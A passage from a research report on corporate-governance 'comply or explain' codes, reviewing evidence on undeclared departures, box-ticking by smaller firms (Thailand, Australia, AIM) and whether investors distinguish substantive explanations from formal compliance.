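| Companies departing from Provision 38 | about 69 | about 63 |
| Declared it | 11 | 27 |
| Did not declare it | about 58 | about 36 |

This rate of undeclared departures is very high, but it can't be generalised to the whole code. The provision was new, and many companies had existing contracts that prevented them from cutting an executive's pension at once. Some had aligned the pensions of only some of their directors, and may have thought that this, or a plan to align the rest, was enough. The FRC considered a company compliant only once it had aligned all of them. In many of these cases, misreading the provision seems more likely than deceit, especially since the FRC was able to spot the departures.

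The pension figures also show that trends in declared compliance can mislead. Between the two years, the number of declared departures more than doubled, while the number of actual departures probably fell a little. Anyone who counted only declarations would have concluded that companies were getting worse. More recent figures need the same caution. *FTSE 350 Boards Embrace Governance as Compliance Levels Climb*, an annual survey by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, reports that 69% of FTSE 350 companies claimed full compliance in 2025, up from 65% in 2024, which could reflect better governance or less candour. Some of the rise in declared departures that the FRC reported for 2026 may likewise reflect only greater openness.

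In 2021 the FRC also detected undeclared departures from at least ten provisions besides the one on pensions. Some companies had no policy requiring directors to keep shares after leaving and wrote that they would consider one later, but did not call this a departure. Others left out parts of the required description of their committees' work. The FRC counts such an omission as a departure in itself, so here too poor description and poor compliance partly overlap.

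In its March 2026 guidance, the FRC still wrote that several companies had reported full compliance without disclosing a "clear departure". It did not say how many companies or in which year. It warned that readers who notice one such error will wonder what else in the annual report is inaccurate.

### How Italian banks obscured departures

A company can avoid declaring a departure from the code without making a plainly false statement. In *Real compliance with the Corporate Governance Code or box-ticking?*, Venanzi, a professor of corporate finance at Roma Tre University, describes how Italian financial companies do this. She studied the 2022 governance reports of 23 listed companies, mostly banks. Thirteen were "champions", chosen mainly because they ranked near the top of a governance index from the consultancy The European House – Ambrosetti. The other ten were banks outside that group.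 The sample included every listed Italian bank that had adopted the code.

Venanzi suspected that the index mainly rewarded things that are easy to verify, such as the number of independent directors or board meetings. She therefore used 17 questions to assess each report on two matters that require a board to use judgement: whether directors were really independent, and whether they received information early enough before meetings. She read the reports and related documents by hand, more than 2,500 pages in total.

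The companies generally had enough independent directors, and often more than the code required. But some of these directors were independent only under Italian law, which is less strict than the code. Most companies also had criteria for deciding when a business relationship compromised a director's independence, as the code requires. Many of these criteria, however, compared the value of the relationship with the company's revenue, when they should have measured how much the director depended on it. A consulting fee that is trivial to a large bank could be most of a director's income. Companies rarely showed how they had applied the criteria to each director, and instead assured readers that they had carried out the checks.

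Under the Italian code, more than nine years on the board also counts against a director's independence. Few companies said whether their directors were within the limit, so a reader had to look for the date each director was first appointed. Two banks gave directors' dates of birth instead. One of the champions had two directors over the limit and did not mention it.

Other companies pointed to more favourable facts or rules. The fund manager Anima had held no separate meeting of its independent directors. It did not call this a departure from the code, but pointed out how many independent directors sat on its board and committees. Another champion had no lead independent director, who coordinates the others, and justified this by citing the looser rules in an earlier version of the code. It had declared that it followed the new version, which called for one.

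The companies were just as vague about when directors received board papers. On average they promised to send them two or three days before a meeting. Some did not report whether they had met this deadline, and others wrote that they had "normally" or "generally" met it. Two companies admitted to exceptions for some of the board's most important decisions, including the strategic plan and the financial results.

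Venanzi found that companies rarely declared a departure openly. The two largest banks, Intesa Sanpaolo and UniCredit, came closest. They refused to set numerical thresholds for directors' business relationships, arguing that thresholds would lead to automatic decisions. Companies are supposed to give reasons like this under "comply or explain", even if readers may disagree with them.

The study is better evidence of how companies obscure departures than of how often they do it. Venanzi describes it as a pilot, with a sample too small for statistical conclusions. It covers only two areas of the code, and its assessment was qualitative and partly subjective. Some of the criticisms go beyond what the code requires. Most champions held only one separate meeting of independent directors in the year, which Venanzi regards as minimal effort but which satisfies the code. Even so, the unreported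 breaches of the nine-year limit and the reliance on an old version of the code are matters of fact. They occurred at companies that a well-known index ranked among the best governed in Italy, in an industry more closely supervised than most.

### Carelessness or intent

None of these documents shows whether a company knew its claim was wrong. Research from Mauritius offers some evidence, because it includes interviews. *The adoption of the corporate governance code in a developing economy* (Soobaroyen and Mahadeo, 2007) compared listed companies' compliance statements with the details in their annual reports, soon after the country adopted a national code. Companies had adopted a number of the requirements satisfactorily, but were more selective about the role of independent directors, directors' pay and how board committees worked in practice. A significant number of the compliance statements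 were unrelated to what the company had adopted, or contradicted it.

Soobaroyen and Mahadeo thought some companies were trying to look compliant in order to appear legitimate, and then interviewed a selection of directors. *Selective compliance with the corporate governance code in Mauritius*, a later version of the research, reports that the interviews largely confirmed that companies were choosing which parts of the code to follow. This suggests that at least some of the mismatch was deliberate, though the evidence comes from one small market where the code was new. The directors also differed on what made a company legitimate, which the researchers thought might explain why some companies adopted much more of the code than others.

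## Do smaller firms tick boxes more than large ones?

Smaller firms probably tick boxes somewhat more than large ones, but the evidence is weaker than people who make the claim usually suppose. Researchers have shown fairly clearly that smaller firms declare less compliance with governance codes than large ones. The box-ticking charge is that when smaller firms do declare compliance, they do less in practice to back it up, which is different from openly departing from a provision. A regulator who confused open departures with box-ticking, whether among small listed companies or smaller AI developers, would penalise firms for being candid.

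The best evidence on whether companies do what their statements say comes from Thailand. Companies that scored well for adopting the national code later broke fewer rules, but the link was weaker among smaller companies. Much of that difference may exist only because small companies break more rules regardless of how much of the code they adopt.

### Smaller firms declare more departures

In the British sample that Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts studied, the fifty smallest companies declared about 1.5 departures each, and the thirty largest 0.6.

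The pattern also holds among fairly small companies. In *Factors influencing corporate governance disclosure of companies listed on the Alternative Exchange*, Scholtz and Smit built an index of how far companies on AltX, the Johannesburg exchange's market for small and medium-sized companies, followed the South African code. Larger companies and those with more debt scored higher, while growth and profitability made no difference.

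In Australia, the stock exchange's own reviews found that smaller companies were more likely to explain than comply, especially over independent directors and board committees. Among companies with a June year-end, the share explaining why they departed from the recommendation on remuneration committees rose from 58% in 2007 to 67% in 2008. The share that neither complied nor explained fell from 10% to 2%, so the rise in explained departures went with better compliance with the comply-or-explain rule.

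Small companies can also disclose less. In *Disclosure of governance information by small and medium-sized companies*, Parsa, Chong and Isimoya (2007) studied companies on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller, growing companies, from 2002 to 2004. Using a checklist based on the British code and the listing rules, they found that companies reported about half of the items on average. Companies with more non-executive directors reported more. But AIM's rules were less strict than the main market's, and a company that omits an item makes no false claim about it.

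### Code adoption and later conduct in Thailand

Researchers need to compare declared compliance with what companies do to find out whether it is real. *Do Firms Decouple Corporate Governance Policy and Practice?* (Ananchotikul, Kouwenberg and Phunnarungsi, 2008) checked whether companies that had adopted more of the Thai code went on to break fewer rules. "Decoupling" means publicly adopting a policy without changing practice.

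The Stock Exchange of Thailand introduced a code of 15 principles in March 2002, on a comply-or-explain basis. The following year it scored listed companies on how much of the code they had adopted, using what they had disclosed for 2002. Ananchotikul and colleagues had scores for 333 companies. They kept only nine of the principles, mainly because some of the other scores already reflected conduct, which would have made the comparison circular. They sorted the nine into three groups and gave each group equal weight:

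- policy statements, such as a written governance policy or a code of ethics;
- shareholders' rights, such as early notice of meetings and voting by proxy;
- the board, such as independent directors, a separate chair and suitable committees.

The average score was 70, and individual companies ranged from 29 to 96.

To measure conduct, the researchers counted the breaches that the stock exchange and the securities regulator announced from 2003 to 2006. There were about 59 a year. In roughly 24, a company had filed documents late or in the wrong way. In another 22 or so, the company's auditor had refused to give its accounts a clean opinion. Most of the rest involved undisclosed information or accounts that needed correcting. There was just one case of fraud, for market manipulation. The authorities announced no breaches by 239 of the 333 companies.

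Companies with higher scores broke fewer rules:

| Companies grouped by adoption score | Average score | Breaches per company per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 47 | 0.33 |
| Second fifth | 65 | 0.20 |
| Middle fifth | 72 | 0.19 |
| Fourth fifth | 78 | 0.13 |
| Highest fifth | 87 | 0.04 |

The link remained when the researchers allowed for debt, past breaches, size and profitability. For a company of average size and profitability with no controlling shareholder, the estimated probability of committing a breach fell from 22% to 15% if its score was 14 points higher (one standard deviation). On average, then, adopting the code seemed to be more than box-ticking.

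The data include only the breaches that regulators detected, so Ananchotikul and colleagues also estimated a model with two equations, one for a company's propensity to break rules and one for the chance that the authorities notice. They assumed that detection depended on a company's past breaches, its size, and whether its profits were unusually high or low. The main results hardly changed, and statistical tests did not favor this model over the simpler one. Models designed for counts of rare events also produced similar results.

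### How much weaker was the link?

The link between adoption and conduct was just under 30% weaker at a company one standard deviation smaller than average, and stronger by about the same amount at one that much larger. It was also weaker at less profitable companies, by about half as much. At 43 "talk-only" firms, which scored in the top third for policy statements but in the bottom third for either shareholders' rights or the board, the link was a little over half as strong as elsewhere, and the evidence that it existed at all was marginal.

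The result on size has a weakness that the researchers mention only in passing. To test whether size changes the link, they multiplied each company's size by its adoption score and put the product into the model. The product was 98% correlated with size, so they left size out as a separate variable. Without it, any tendency for small companies to break more rules regardless of their score would show up as a weaker link. In the simpler models, which included size separately, small companies broke more rules, and a rough calculation suggests that this could explain most of the difference. The results on profitability and talk-only firms have a similar problem.

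About four in ten breaches were late or incorrect filings, and a company with only two accountants may well file late even if its board takes the code seriously. But when Ananchotikul and colleagues repeated the analysis giving more weight to severe breaches, they got very similar results.

Companies also choose how much of the code to adopt, so some other factor could explain both adoption and good conduct. To address this, the researchers predicted each company's score partly from whether a foreign institution owned at least 1% of its shares, and used the predicted score instead of the real one. The average link between scores and good conduct disappeared, though the difference between large and small companies remained. If the method is sound, a typical Thai company adopted the code only symbolically. The researchers gave this result little weight because their predictions explained only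 a tenth of the variation in scores. Foreign institutions may also avoid companies that look likely to break rules, which is another reason to doubt the result.

Large companies might also have lobbied the authorities not to announce their breaches. Ananchotikul and colleagues thought this unlikely, because Thailand's powerful business families would presumably have the most influence, yet family-controlled companies had no fewer detected breaches than others.

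In the Thai figures, a small company was more likely to get into trouble later than a large one with the same score, so investors could rely less on a small company's score. It is plausible that small companies' compliance was also more superficial, but the study does not establish this.

### Inside smaller companies

Evidence from elsewhere is just as mixed. In Greece, the companies that copied others' explanations word for word were mostly small. In Italy, the gap between formal and actual compliance was wider for some groups of smaller companies, but size had no significant effect once researchers allowed for the make-up of the board.

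Interviews with directors and company secretaries at 19 smaller Australian companies, all outside the country's 300 largest, suggest how empty compliance arises. Several companies had set up nomination and remuneration committees only because it was easy. In one, three of the four directors sat on every committee and the fourth usually attended as a guest, so each committee was nearly the whole board. Some recently listed companies had acquired a set of governance policies for the listing and changed little else. An experienced director said that governance is a low priority for a company preparing to float, so it buys a statement and ends up with policies that nobody has read. One interviewee was glad that a hundred other companies had reported first, because the interviewee's company could use their wording.

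But other interviewees had come to value their committees. Most also wanted more independent directors, and as a group they were keener on them than interviewees at larger companies. One company had to look for independent directors because its only remaining directors had ties to major shareholders, which had left it unable to take decisions. The interviewees were a small group of volunteers talking about their own companies, so their accounts cannot show how common either attitude is. But they suggest that small companies are not generally more cynical about governance.

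A company can also have the right number of independent directors but give them little chance to be effective. Chen (2019), in *A one-size-fits-all approach to corporate governance codes*, looked for this among companies listed in Hong Kong and Singapore. Smaller companies did not necessarily have a lower proportion of independent directors, but there was some evidence that they paid them less and had them serve on several committees at once. A director who sits on three committees for a small fee probably has less time for each, though Chen did not measure how well the directors did their work. Many larger companies also overloaded their independent directors.

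If small companies were more prone to box-ticking, they might benefit less from complying. Christensen, Kent and colleagues (2015), in *Do corporate governance recommendations improve the performance and accountability of small listed companies?*, tested this on Australia's 2003 recommendations. Small and large companies both moved significantly towards compliance when the recommendations came in. In both groups, forming an audit committee was associated with better earnings quality, which roughly means that reported profits were a more reliable guide to the business. Following the other recommendations was not systematically associated with better performance or earnings quality.

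These results give little support to the idea that small firms tick boxes more than large ones, since the one benefit appeared at both. Where no benefit appeared, the companies may have complied in form only, or the recommendation may have little effect. An earlier version of the research, *Are corporate governance recommendations relevant for small companies?* (2011), found that small companies benefited from separating the chair and chief executive, but not from forming an audit committee. It measured companies partly by their performance, so the two versions are not directly comparable, but the change in findings is a reason not to rely heavily on the result for any single recommendation.

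### A code written for smaller companies

If the problem is that codes suit large companies, an obvious solution is to write a separate one for smaller companies. The Quoted Companies Alliance (QCA), a British membership organisation for small and medium-sized listed companies, has published one since about 2013. The legal reference service Lexis+ describes it as ten high-level principles that companies apply on a comply-or-explain basis. Companies review their compliance every year and publish their explanations on their websites and in their annual reports.

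The current edition dates from 2023. According to the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars, the disclosures it recommends include the company's succession plans, its pay policy and how the board dealt with challenges during the year. A company should also say when the next external review of the board's performance will take place, or explain why none is planned.

The code became important in September 2018, when the London Stock Exchange began to require every AIM company to name a recognised code and explain how it complied. *AIM Corporate Governance*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that 826 of 927 AIM companies (89%) chose the QCA's code, while only 55 (6%) chose the UK Corporate Governance Code, which companies on the main market follow. By November 2023 almost 900 companies were using the QCA's code, according to the Quoted Companies Alliance's (2023) announcement of the new edition.

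After the rule changed, the share of AIM companies that explained how their boards made sure people recognised ethical standards rose from 24% to 80%, according to *Aim-listed companies improve governance reporting*, IR Impact's account of a review by the QCA and an accountancy firm. Such a large, quick rise would be expected whether companies had started to take ethics seriously or had only added a paragraph to their websites.

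In the QCA's survey, 39% of AIM companies said that applying the code had helped their business, according to the law firm Gateley's *QCA research report on corporate governance on AIM*. Companies denied that applying the code was a box-ticking exercise and said it had prompted difficult conversations about subjects such as succession. Some may well have had those conversations, but a company has no reason to tell the organisation behind the code that it only ticks the boxes.

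*Supporting growth flexibly* describes the QCA's September 2025 analysis of disclosures by all companies on AIM and on Aquis, a rival market, and by a group of main-market companies in a transitional category. Companies worth less than £5 million were twice as likely to "apply the Code flexibly" as those worth more than £100 million, according to Board Agenda's *Get a flexible headstart on governance* (2025). The phrase presumably means that they departed from parts of the code and explained why. The QCA took the figure as clear evidence that its code was working, since companies could adopt it early and follow more of it as they grew.

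That is a reasonable reading, but the ratio does not show how many companies departed from the code, or whether the others really followed it. Compliance is also hard to check because the code consists of broad principles. An outsider can more easily tell whether a chair has served for more than nine years than whether a board has planned properly for succession.

### AIM drops "comply or explain"

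Less than a year later, the London Stock Exchange came to a very different conclusion. In *AIM Notice 62* (2026), published in June, it proposed to stop requiring AIM companies to comply or explain against any code. It said many companies felt compelled to follow standardised provisions instead of explaining their own approach. The exchange confirmed the change in August in *AIM Notice 64* (2026), writing that the regime had become "comply only" and that the feedback on this had been "overwhelming".

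AIM companies can now use a recognised code as a framework without having to report against it. Instead, they must describe five things that investors told the exchange they look at: board composition, directors' roles and responsibilities, pay and performance, risk and controls, and relations with investors.

The exchange received 30 responses to its proposals as a whole. Just over 70% of respondents supported moving away from "comply or explain", the lowest support among the proposals for which it gave a figure. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland (2026), the professional body for company secretaries, argued that the old rule already offered enormous flexibility. It thought companies that claimed to feel compelled were "protesting too much", because investors are entitled to disagree with a company's approach, and if they do, perhaps the company should reconsider. According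 to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the QCA was concerned that investors could lose confidence in AIM companies' governance. ICAEW, the accountants' institute, asked in *Proposed amendments to the AIM Rules* (2026) whether a company could now use a code as a private reference point without telling the market which one.

The exchange's account and the QCA's figures could both be right. The smallest companies might depart from the code twice as often as the larger ones and still do so rarely. The pressure to comply might also fall mainly on the larger AIM companies, because more institutional investors own their shares. But the exchange relied on what companies and other market participants told it, at a time when it was trying to attract more companies to AIM. It did not publish a check of whether companies' claims to comply were true.

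### Money, scrutiny or a poor fit?

People usually give one of three reasons why small companies would tick boxes more: the companies have less money and fewer staff, outsiders watch them less closely, or the provisions were never meant for them.

A shortage of money seems to affect some provisions much more than others. The Australian interviewees found it hard to put a figure on the cost of governance, but most said it was mainly the company secretary's time. One put the outside legal costs at under A$10,000. Directors cost more. One company paid its non-executives A$35,000 a year for twelve meetings, and an interviewee remarked that a skilled toolmaker was usually better value. If directors cost much more than documents, a small company will tend to have the right policies but too few directors with the time to apply them. Outsiders can't tell this apart from insincerity. Professor Mak,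 whom Business Times (2015) quoted on companies in Singapore, argued similarly that small companies forced to comply use up valuable resources while "attaining only governance in form".

Smaller companies' reporting is also weaker on subjects outside governance codes. According to the law firm Ashurst, the Financial Reporting Council found in 2025 that smaller listed companies' reporting in general fell short of the standard in the FTSE 350. This suggests that the cause is more a shortage of people to write reports than a particular attitude to governance.

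Weaker scrutiny is harder to assess because it could make box-ticking either more or less likely. A company that nobody watches can get away with an empty claim, but it also gains little by making one. Ananchotikul and colleagues suggested that this lack of benefit might explain why they found so little symbolic adoption in Thailand, where few outside investors press for reform: "why would firms stage a play if there is no (relevant) audience?" They contrasted Thai firms with large American companies, which investors watch constantly. Their work built on that of the management researchers Westphal and Zajac, who had studied 570 American firms that adopted long-term incentive plans for their top managers. At least 21% of those firms never granted anything under the plans.

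The Thai study does not give clear evidence on whether regulators scrutinise larger companies more closely. In some versions of its two-equation model, the authorities appeared less likely to detect breaches at larger companies, the opposite of what the scrutiny explanation requires. But those versions allowed size to affect only detection, not conduct. If large companies behaved better, this would have shown up in the model as poorer detection.

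Investors' attention may matter more than size. When the Financial Reporting Council interviewed the chairs of more than 40 medium-sized and smaller companies in 2006, many said they struggled to get investors to discuss governance and felt under pressure to comply as a result. A small company might tick a box because it expects nobody to read its explanation. The Italian evidence also points to investors' attention, since companies whose institutional investors attended general meetings had better procedures even after allowing for size.

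Many provisions are written for companies with large boards. Scholtz and Smit list several that can be too costly or impractical for small South African companies, including a full-time company secretary, an internal audit department and an audit committee of three independent non-executives. Some regulators have begun to recognise this problem. According to Starling Insights, the Monetary Authority of Singapore is considering requirements tailored to different kinds of company.

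The Australian interviews help to separate poor fit from lack of money, at least for some provisions. Nomination committees cost almost nothing, but some companies that set them up found them useless. Most companies wanted independent directors, though some could not afford them. It would make sense to exempt small companies from provisions that don't suit them, and to give them more time or help with those they can't afford. Nobody has separated the two problems in a large sample, or compared small companies that differ only in how closely investors watch them.

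AIM offers a partial test of the idea that smaller firms tick boxes because the codes don't suit them. Nearly nine in ten AIM companies had chosen a code written for companies like them, but the exchange still heard that they complied because they felt they had to. If that feedback was accurate, unsuitable provisions cannot be the whole explanation. Under the new rules, AIM companies no longer have to measure themselves against any code, which will allow another test. If their descriptions of their boards remain as formulaic as before, the code was probably not the main reason.

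## Do investors tell substance from form?

Investors seem to be poor at telling substance from form, though the evidence is somewhat indirect. "Comply or explain" works only if shareholders read companies' reasons for departing from the code and respond to them. Many seem to look instead at whether the company complies, or at how its shares are doing. British companies that explain their departures well have performed better than those that explain them badly, but this doesn't mean investors noticed the explanations, and one test of share returns suggests they overlooked them.

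### Comply or breach, comply or perform

Critics say some shareholders treat the code as a set of rigid rules and won't consider a reason for departing from it. Reddy calls this "comply or breach", a phrase Coombes and Wong coined in 2004. A board with such shareholders gains nothing by explaining well. Richard Hopper made this complaint in a letter to the Financial Times in November 2005, which Faure-Grimaud and colleagues quote, though as chairman of Informa he was hardly a neutral witness. He wrote that some shareholder organisations ignored explanations at best, and at worst criticised the company for "not achieving a full set of ticked boxes".

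The publisher Pearson gave in to the pressure. It had no senior independent director, and wrote in its 2002 annual report that it had been satisfied with its own arrangement, under which the chairman had to share any shareholder's complaint with the other directors. It still announced that it would appoint a senior independent director, "recognising the appetite to formalise these processes".

The other pattern is "comply or perform", in which investors tolerate departures from the code while the company does well and object when it does badly. MacNeil and Li (2006), in *"Comply or Explain": market discipline and non-compliance with the Combined Code*, studied FTSE 100 companies that persistently departed from the code. They found a prima facie link between a company's share price and investors' tolerance of its departures. Investors appeared to rely on the share price because it was easier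 than judging whether the company's own arrangement was as good as the one in the code.

Morrison, the supermarket group that described its departures without giving reasons, fits this pattern closely. It had departed from six of the eight provisions studied by Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, and shareholders apparently did not raise the matter while results were good. In 2004 Morrison took over its rival Safeway, and that July it issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, quickly followed by three more. Under pressure from shareholders, the company appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. Its shares kept pace with the market until the first warning, then trailed the FTSE 100 by nearly 40% over the next year.

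Faure-Grimaud and colleagues conclude from the case that shareholders stepped in only after the damage, and then pushed the company to comply rather than to explain itself better. This is one company, chosen because it illustrates the point, but the wider sample is consistent with it. Companies in that sample rarely improved an explanation before switching to full compliance, so any pressure from investors was probably to comply.

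The companies with poor explanations switched to compliance soonest, which may mean that investors pressed hardest where the reasons were weakest. But those companies may also have given way more easily because they had no real reason to depart from the code.

### Marks & Spencer

The best-known dispute over a departure from the code concerned Marks & Spencer's 2008 decision to make its chief executive, Sir Stuart Rose, executive chairman as well. The head of Legal & General Investment Management, a significant shareholder, said the company should be complying and not explaining. The remark is a clear example of "comply or breach" because it rejects the explanation without discussing it.

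Most shareholders were less strict. At the annual meeting on 9 July, 6% of investors voted against Rose's reappointment and 16% abstained, according to Marketing Week's *Rose retains M&S executive chairman role* (2008). The other 78% supported him, although the company had issued a profit warning a week earlier. The Irish Times' *Marks Spencer's Stuart Rose survives shareholder rebellion* still called the vote one of the biggest British shareholder rebellions of recent years. Even a board that wins such a vote comfortably may decide that departing from the code isn't worth the trouble.

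The opposition grew. In 2009 a group of local authority pension funds proposed that the company appoint a new chairman by the end of July 2010, a year earlier than it planned. More than 40% of shareholders backed the proposal or abstained, according to The Independent's *M&S bruised by vote on succession plan*. Investors may have been applying "comply or perform", losing patience as trading worsened, but there are other possible explanations. The two votes were on different questions, and shareholders in 2009 were also annoyed about pay and had had another year to see how the arrangement worked.

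The votes also don't show whether investors had weighed the company's reasons, because an investor who read them carefully and found them weak would have voted the same way as one who never read them. At the 2008 meeting, the company said it was "entirely convinced" that Rose was right to hold both posts, and its deputy chairman said Rose had the right skills to finish the job. The company gave little reasoning for these conclusions, although it did set an end date of 2011.

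### How a flexible code becomes a checklist

Fund managers have good practical reasons not to read explanations closely. In 2017 the average annual report of a FTSE 350 company had 170 pages, of which 104 were narrative rather than accounts, according to figures that Reddy cites. A fund that held shares in every company in the index would have had more than 36,000 pages of narrative to read. It is much easier to check which of the code's provisions each company follows.

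Free-riding weakens the incentive further. Suppose a fund owns 2% of a company and spends £50,000 investigating its board and pressing for a change that makes the company worth £1 million more. The fund's shares gain £20,000, so it has lost £30,000, while the other shareholders have gained £980,000 without spending anything. Each shareholder would therefore rather someone else did the work. A fund that dislikes what it sees can also sell its shares instead.

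Many funds therefore pay a proxy adviser, a firm that tells institutional investors how to vote at shareholder meetings. One adviser can read for many clients, but advisers are short of time too, because most annual meetings fall in the same few months. Reddy argues that they rarely consider a company's circumstances or fully accept its explanations, and cites ISS, one of the largest advisers. Its 2018 guidelines for sustainability-minded investors recommended opposing, on principle, any combination of the roles of chair and chief executive. Its competitor Glass Lewis was more flexible. If an executive chaired the board but the company had a senior independent director, Glass Lewis would not automatically recommend voting against the head of the nomination committee.

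The same thing happens in the United States, which has no general "comply or explain" code. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *In Search of Good Corporate Governance* (2022) describes how large fund managers prefer uniform voting guidelines because they can't afford to research every company they own. The three largest, BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, together cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies, so a company that doesn't fit their guidelines is at a considerable disadvantage.

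How much proxy advisers matter depends on whether investors follow them, and here the evidence is mixed. Reddy cites three studies:

- Cotter and colleagues found that American mutual funds that were clients of ISS consistently voted in line with its advice.
- Choi and colleagues, who looked at how mutual funds voted in elections of directors, suggested that funds used the advice as one input into their own assessment.
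- Schouten suggested that investors put their own effort into votes that could have a large effect on the value of their portfolio.

These findings can be reconciled. A fund that agrees with ISS nine times out of ten may be following its advice, or may have chosen an adviser that shares its views. If Schouten is right, investors examine their large holdings themselves and leave the rest to the adviser, so small companies' explanations would get the least attention. The Financial Reporting Council thought in 2012 that smaller institutions and foreign investors were the most likely to rely on advisers, since foreign investors know less about how British companies are run. The advisers' influence has presumably grown as foreign ownership of British shares has increased.

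Governance ratings simplify even more, because a rating firm cannot watch boards at work and has to score what it can see from outside. In its 2017 Good Governance Index, for example, the Institute of Directors checked whether the chair and chief executive were different people and whether the chair was independent. It made no allowance for a company's circumstances or its explanation. A low score can bring bad publicity, as when a newspaper reported that year that GlaxoSmithKline had come last. Ratings can also be too generous, as Venanzi found in Italy.

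People still make this complaint. HSF Kramer's *FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*, which covers the regulator's 2026 guidance, mentions concerns that some investors favour full compliance over an approach tailored to the company.

### Good explanations and share returns

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues used share prices to test investors' attention. For each year of their FTSE 350 sample, which ran to 2004, they formed two hypothetical portfolios. The first held companies that complied fully with the code or gave specific reasons for departing from it. The second held companies that departed and gave only general reasons or none. The first portfolio returned 5% more a year on average.

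In related work, two of the same researchers, Arcot and Bruno, compared companies of similar size and ratio of book value to market value, since both tend to affect returns. The gap then grew to more than 12% a year. Companies that complied did not have significantly higher returns than those that did not, and companies that departed from the code for specific reasons did about as well as those that complied.

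Faure-Grimaud and colleagues concluded that investors were not paying attention. If many investors had used the explanations to tell well-run companies from badly run ones, they would have bought shares in the well-run companies and sold shares in the others. The well-run companies' share prices would have risen at once, leaving little extra return for later buyers. The researchers argued that a gap in returns of 12% a year is hardly compatible with investors doing this on a large scale.

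The size of the gap is also a reason for caution, because it is a lot to earn from reading a public document. The researchers admit that they did not allow for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising, and that it probably differed between the groups. If companies whose shares had already done well also wrote the careful explanations, part of the gap would come from momentum rather than governance. The sample may also have distorted the result, because it consisted of companies that were in the index at the end of 2003 and so left out any that had failed or shrunk before then.

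### Good explanations and profits

Arcot and Bruno later looked at profits in a chapter of Arcot's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Corporate Finance* (2007). They scored each company on eight provisions, giving five points for following a provision or explaining a departure in detail, one to four points for a weaker explanation, and none for no explanation. A company that followed every provision and one that explained every departure in detail would therefore both score the maximum of 40. They compared each company's score with its return on assets in the following year (earnings before interest and tax, divided by total assets), relative to others in its industry.

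Companies' returns did not vary significantly with full compliance or the number of departures, but they rose with the score that gave credit for explanations. A score one standard deviation higher, or about five points, went with a return 0.7 percentage points higher, compared with an average return of 4.9%. Companies with a detailed reason for every departure earned 2.6 percentage points more than the rest. Those with at least one departure that they left unexplained, or explained uninformatively, earned 1.3 percentage points less.

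Reddy relies on thin evidence in citing this work to show that companies with good reasons for departing from the code outperform companies that comply fully. Only 55 of the 1,282 annual observations had a detailed reason for every departure, and because companies tended to repeat their explanations, these probably came from far fewer than 55 companies. In one regression, the difference between companies with detailed reasons and other companies that departed was not statistically significant. Companies with detailed reasons also did no better than companies that had complied throughout the period. Their advantage over compliant companies as a whole seems to have come from companies that switched to full compliance during the period and performed worse than both groups, even after switching.

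Arcot and Bruno take this third group's poor results as a sign that mechanical compliance does not help. "Comply or perform" offers another explanation. If investors press companies to comply when their results are bad, as they did at Morrison, the newly compliant companies will include many that were already in trouble, which would make compliance look useless or even harmful.

### Do investors pay more for good explanations?

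Other researchers have used Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. It measures investors' opinion of a company more directly, because a high Q means they will pay well above book value for it.

Luo and Salterio (2014), in *Governance Quality in a "Comply or Explain" Governance Disclosure Regime*, scored Canadian companies on 47 recommended practices. A company got one point for following a practice, two for explaining an alternative that served the same purpose, and none for departing from the practice without explanation. Luo and Salterio scored explained alternatives higher because they reasoned that the code's practices suit the average company, so one that goes to the trouble of designing and explaining its own arrangement probably benefits from it. Canadian companies did use the code's flexibility, with fewer than 7% following all 47 practices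 and about 45% following between 42 and 46. Having an independent chair was the practice they adopted least often and explained most often.

Higher scores were strongly associated with a higher Q and weakly associated with a higher return on equity. When Luo and Salterio used conventional scores, which treat an explained departure as inferior to compliance or as no better than silence, these links weakened or disappeared. This suggests that the explanations carried real information. But the study covers only 2006 and did not control for reverse causation, as Ali (2024) points out in *Real Effects of the German Corporate Governance Code*. For example, a founder who has built a highly valued company might still chair it with shareholders' approval, and the company might explain the arrangement confidently. It would have a high score and a high Q, but its success would have come before the explanation.

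Ullah, Ahmad, Akbar and colleagues (2021) tried harder to deal with this problem in *Governance disclosure quality and market valuation of firms in UK and Germany*. They matched 60 large German companies with 60 British ones of similar size and read their governance reports for 2007 to 2011. They controlled for each company's valuation in the previous year and for lasting differences between companies, so a company that had always been highly valued would not by itself produce a link. Better scores still went with a higher Q in Britain. In Germany the link was positive but not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that German investors depend less on published explanations because employees, banks and large shareholders sit on the supervisory board and can find things out for themselves.

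In their index, however, Ullah and colleagues gave full compliance the top mark of 5 and scored every other company from 1 to 5 by the average quality of its explanations. A company that departed from one provision out of fifty without explanation would score 1, while a company with twenty well-explained departures would score 5. The index also combines compliance with explanation, so the British result could mean that investors value good explanations, or only that they value compliance. The index can't establish their conclusion that "comply or explain" is working well.

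They also found that companies in both countries had lower valuations when institutional investors held larger blocks of their shares, and higher valuations when families, individuals or other companies did. They attribute this to weak monitoring by institutions, which spread their money over many companies. The finding fits the free-riding argument, although institutions may also just prefer large, mature companies with lower valuations.

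The British value study and the earlier British returns test are hard to reconcile. If investors recognise a good explanation, they pay more for the shares straight away and earn ordinary returns afterwards. If they miss it, the shares stay cheap until the company's quality becomes obvious, and returns are then high. So a higher Q suggests that investors noticed, and higher later returns suggest that they did not. Investors may have learned to pay attention between 2004 and 2007, but it is at least as likely that one or both results reflect something else.

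### Does performance come first?

Reverse causation could explain some of these findings but not all. A successful board can depart from the code because shareholders will not object, and a struggling one may comply to avoid criticism. Companies that depart from the code would then appear to perform well, which is close to what MacNeil and Li observed. However, a board that knows shareholders will tolerate a departure has little reason to explain it carefully. If tolerance were the only explanation, companies that departed without giving a reason should have done well too, but in Britain they did badly.

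More plausibly, good management produces both good results and good explanations. Directors who have thought about why they need an unusual board have probably also thought about the business. In that case, a better explanation would not raise profits, and a regulator who forced companies to write more would not make them better run. Investors could still treat a good explanation as a sign of quality, at least until every company learned to imitate one.

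The recent German evidence is less encouraging. Ali studied listed German companies from 2015 to 2018 and found that the combined index of compliance and explanation quality had no positive effect on performance. Among large companies, both specific and generic explanations were associated with worse performance. Ali suggests that investors may take any explanation as a sign of trouble and prefer compliance. Another possibility is that companies in trouble have more to explain.

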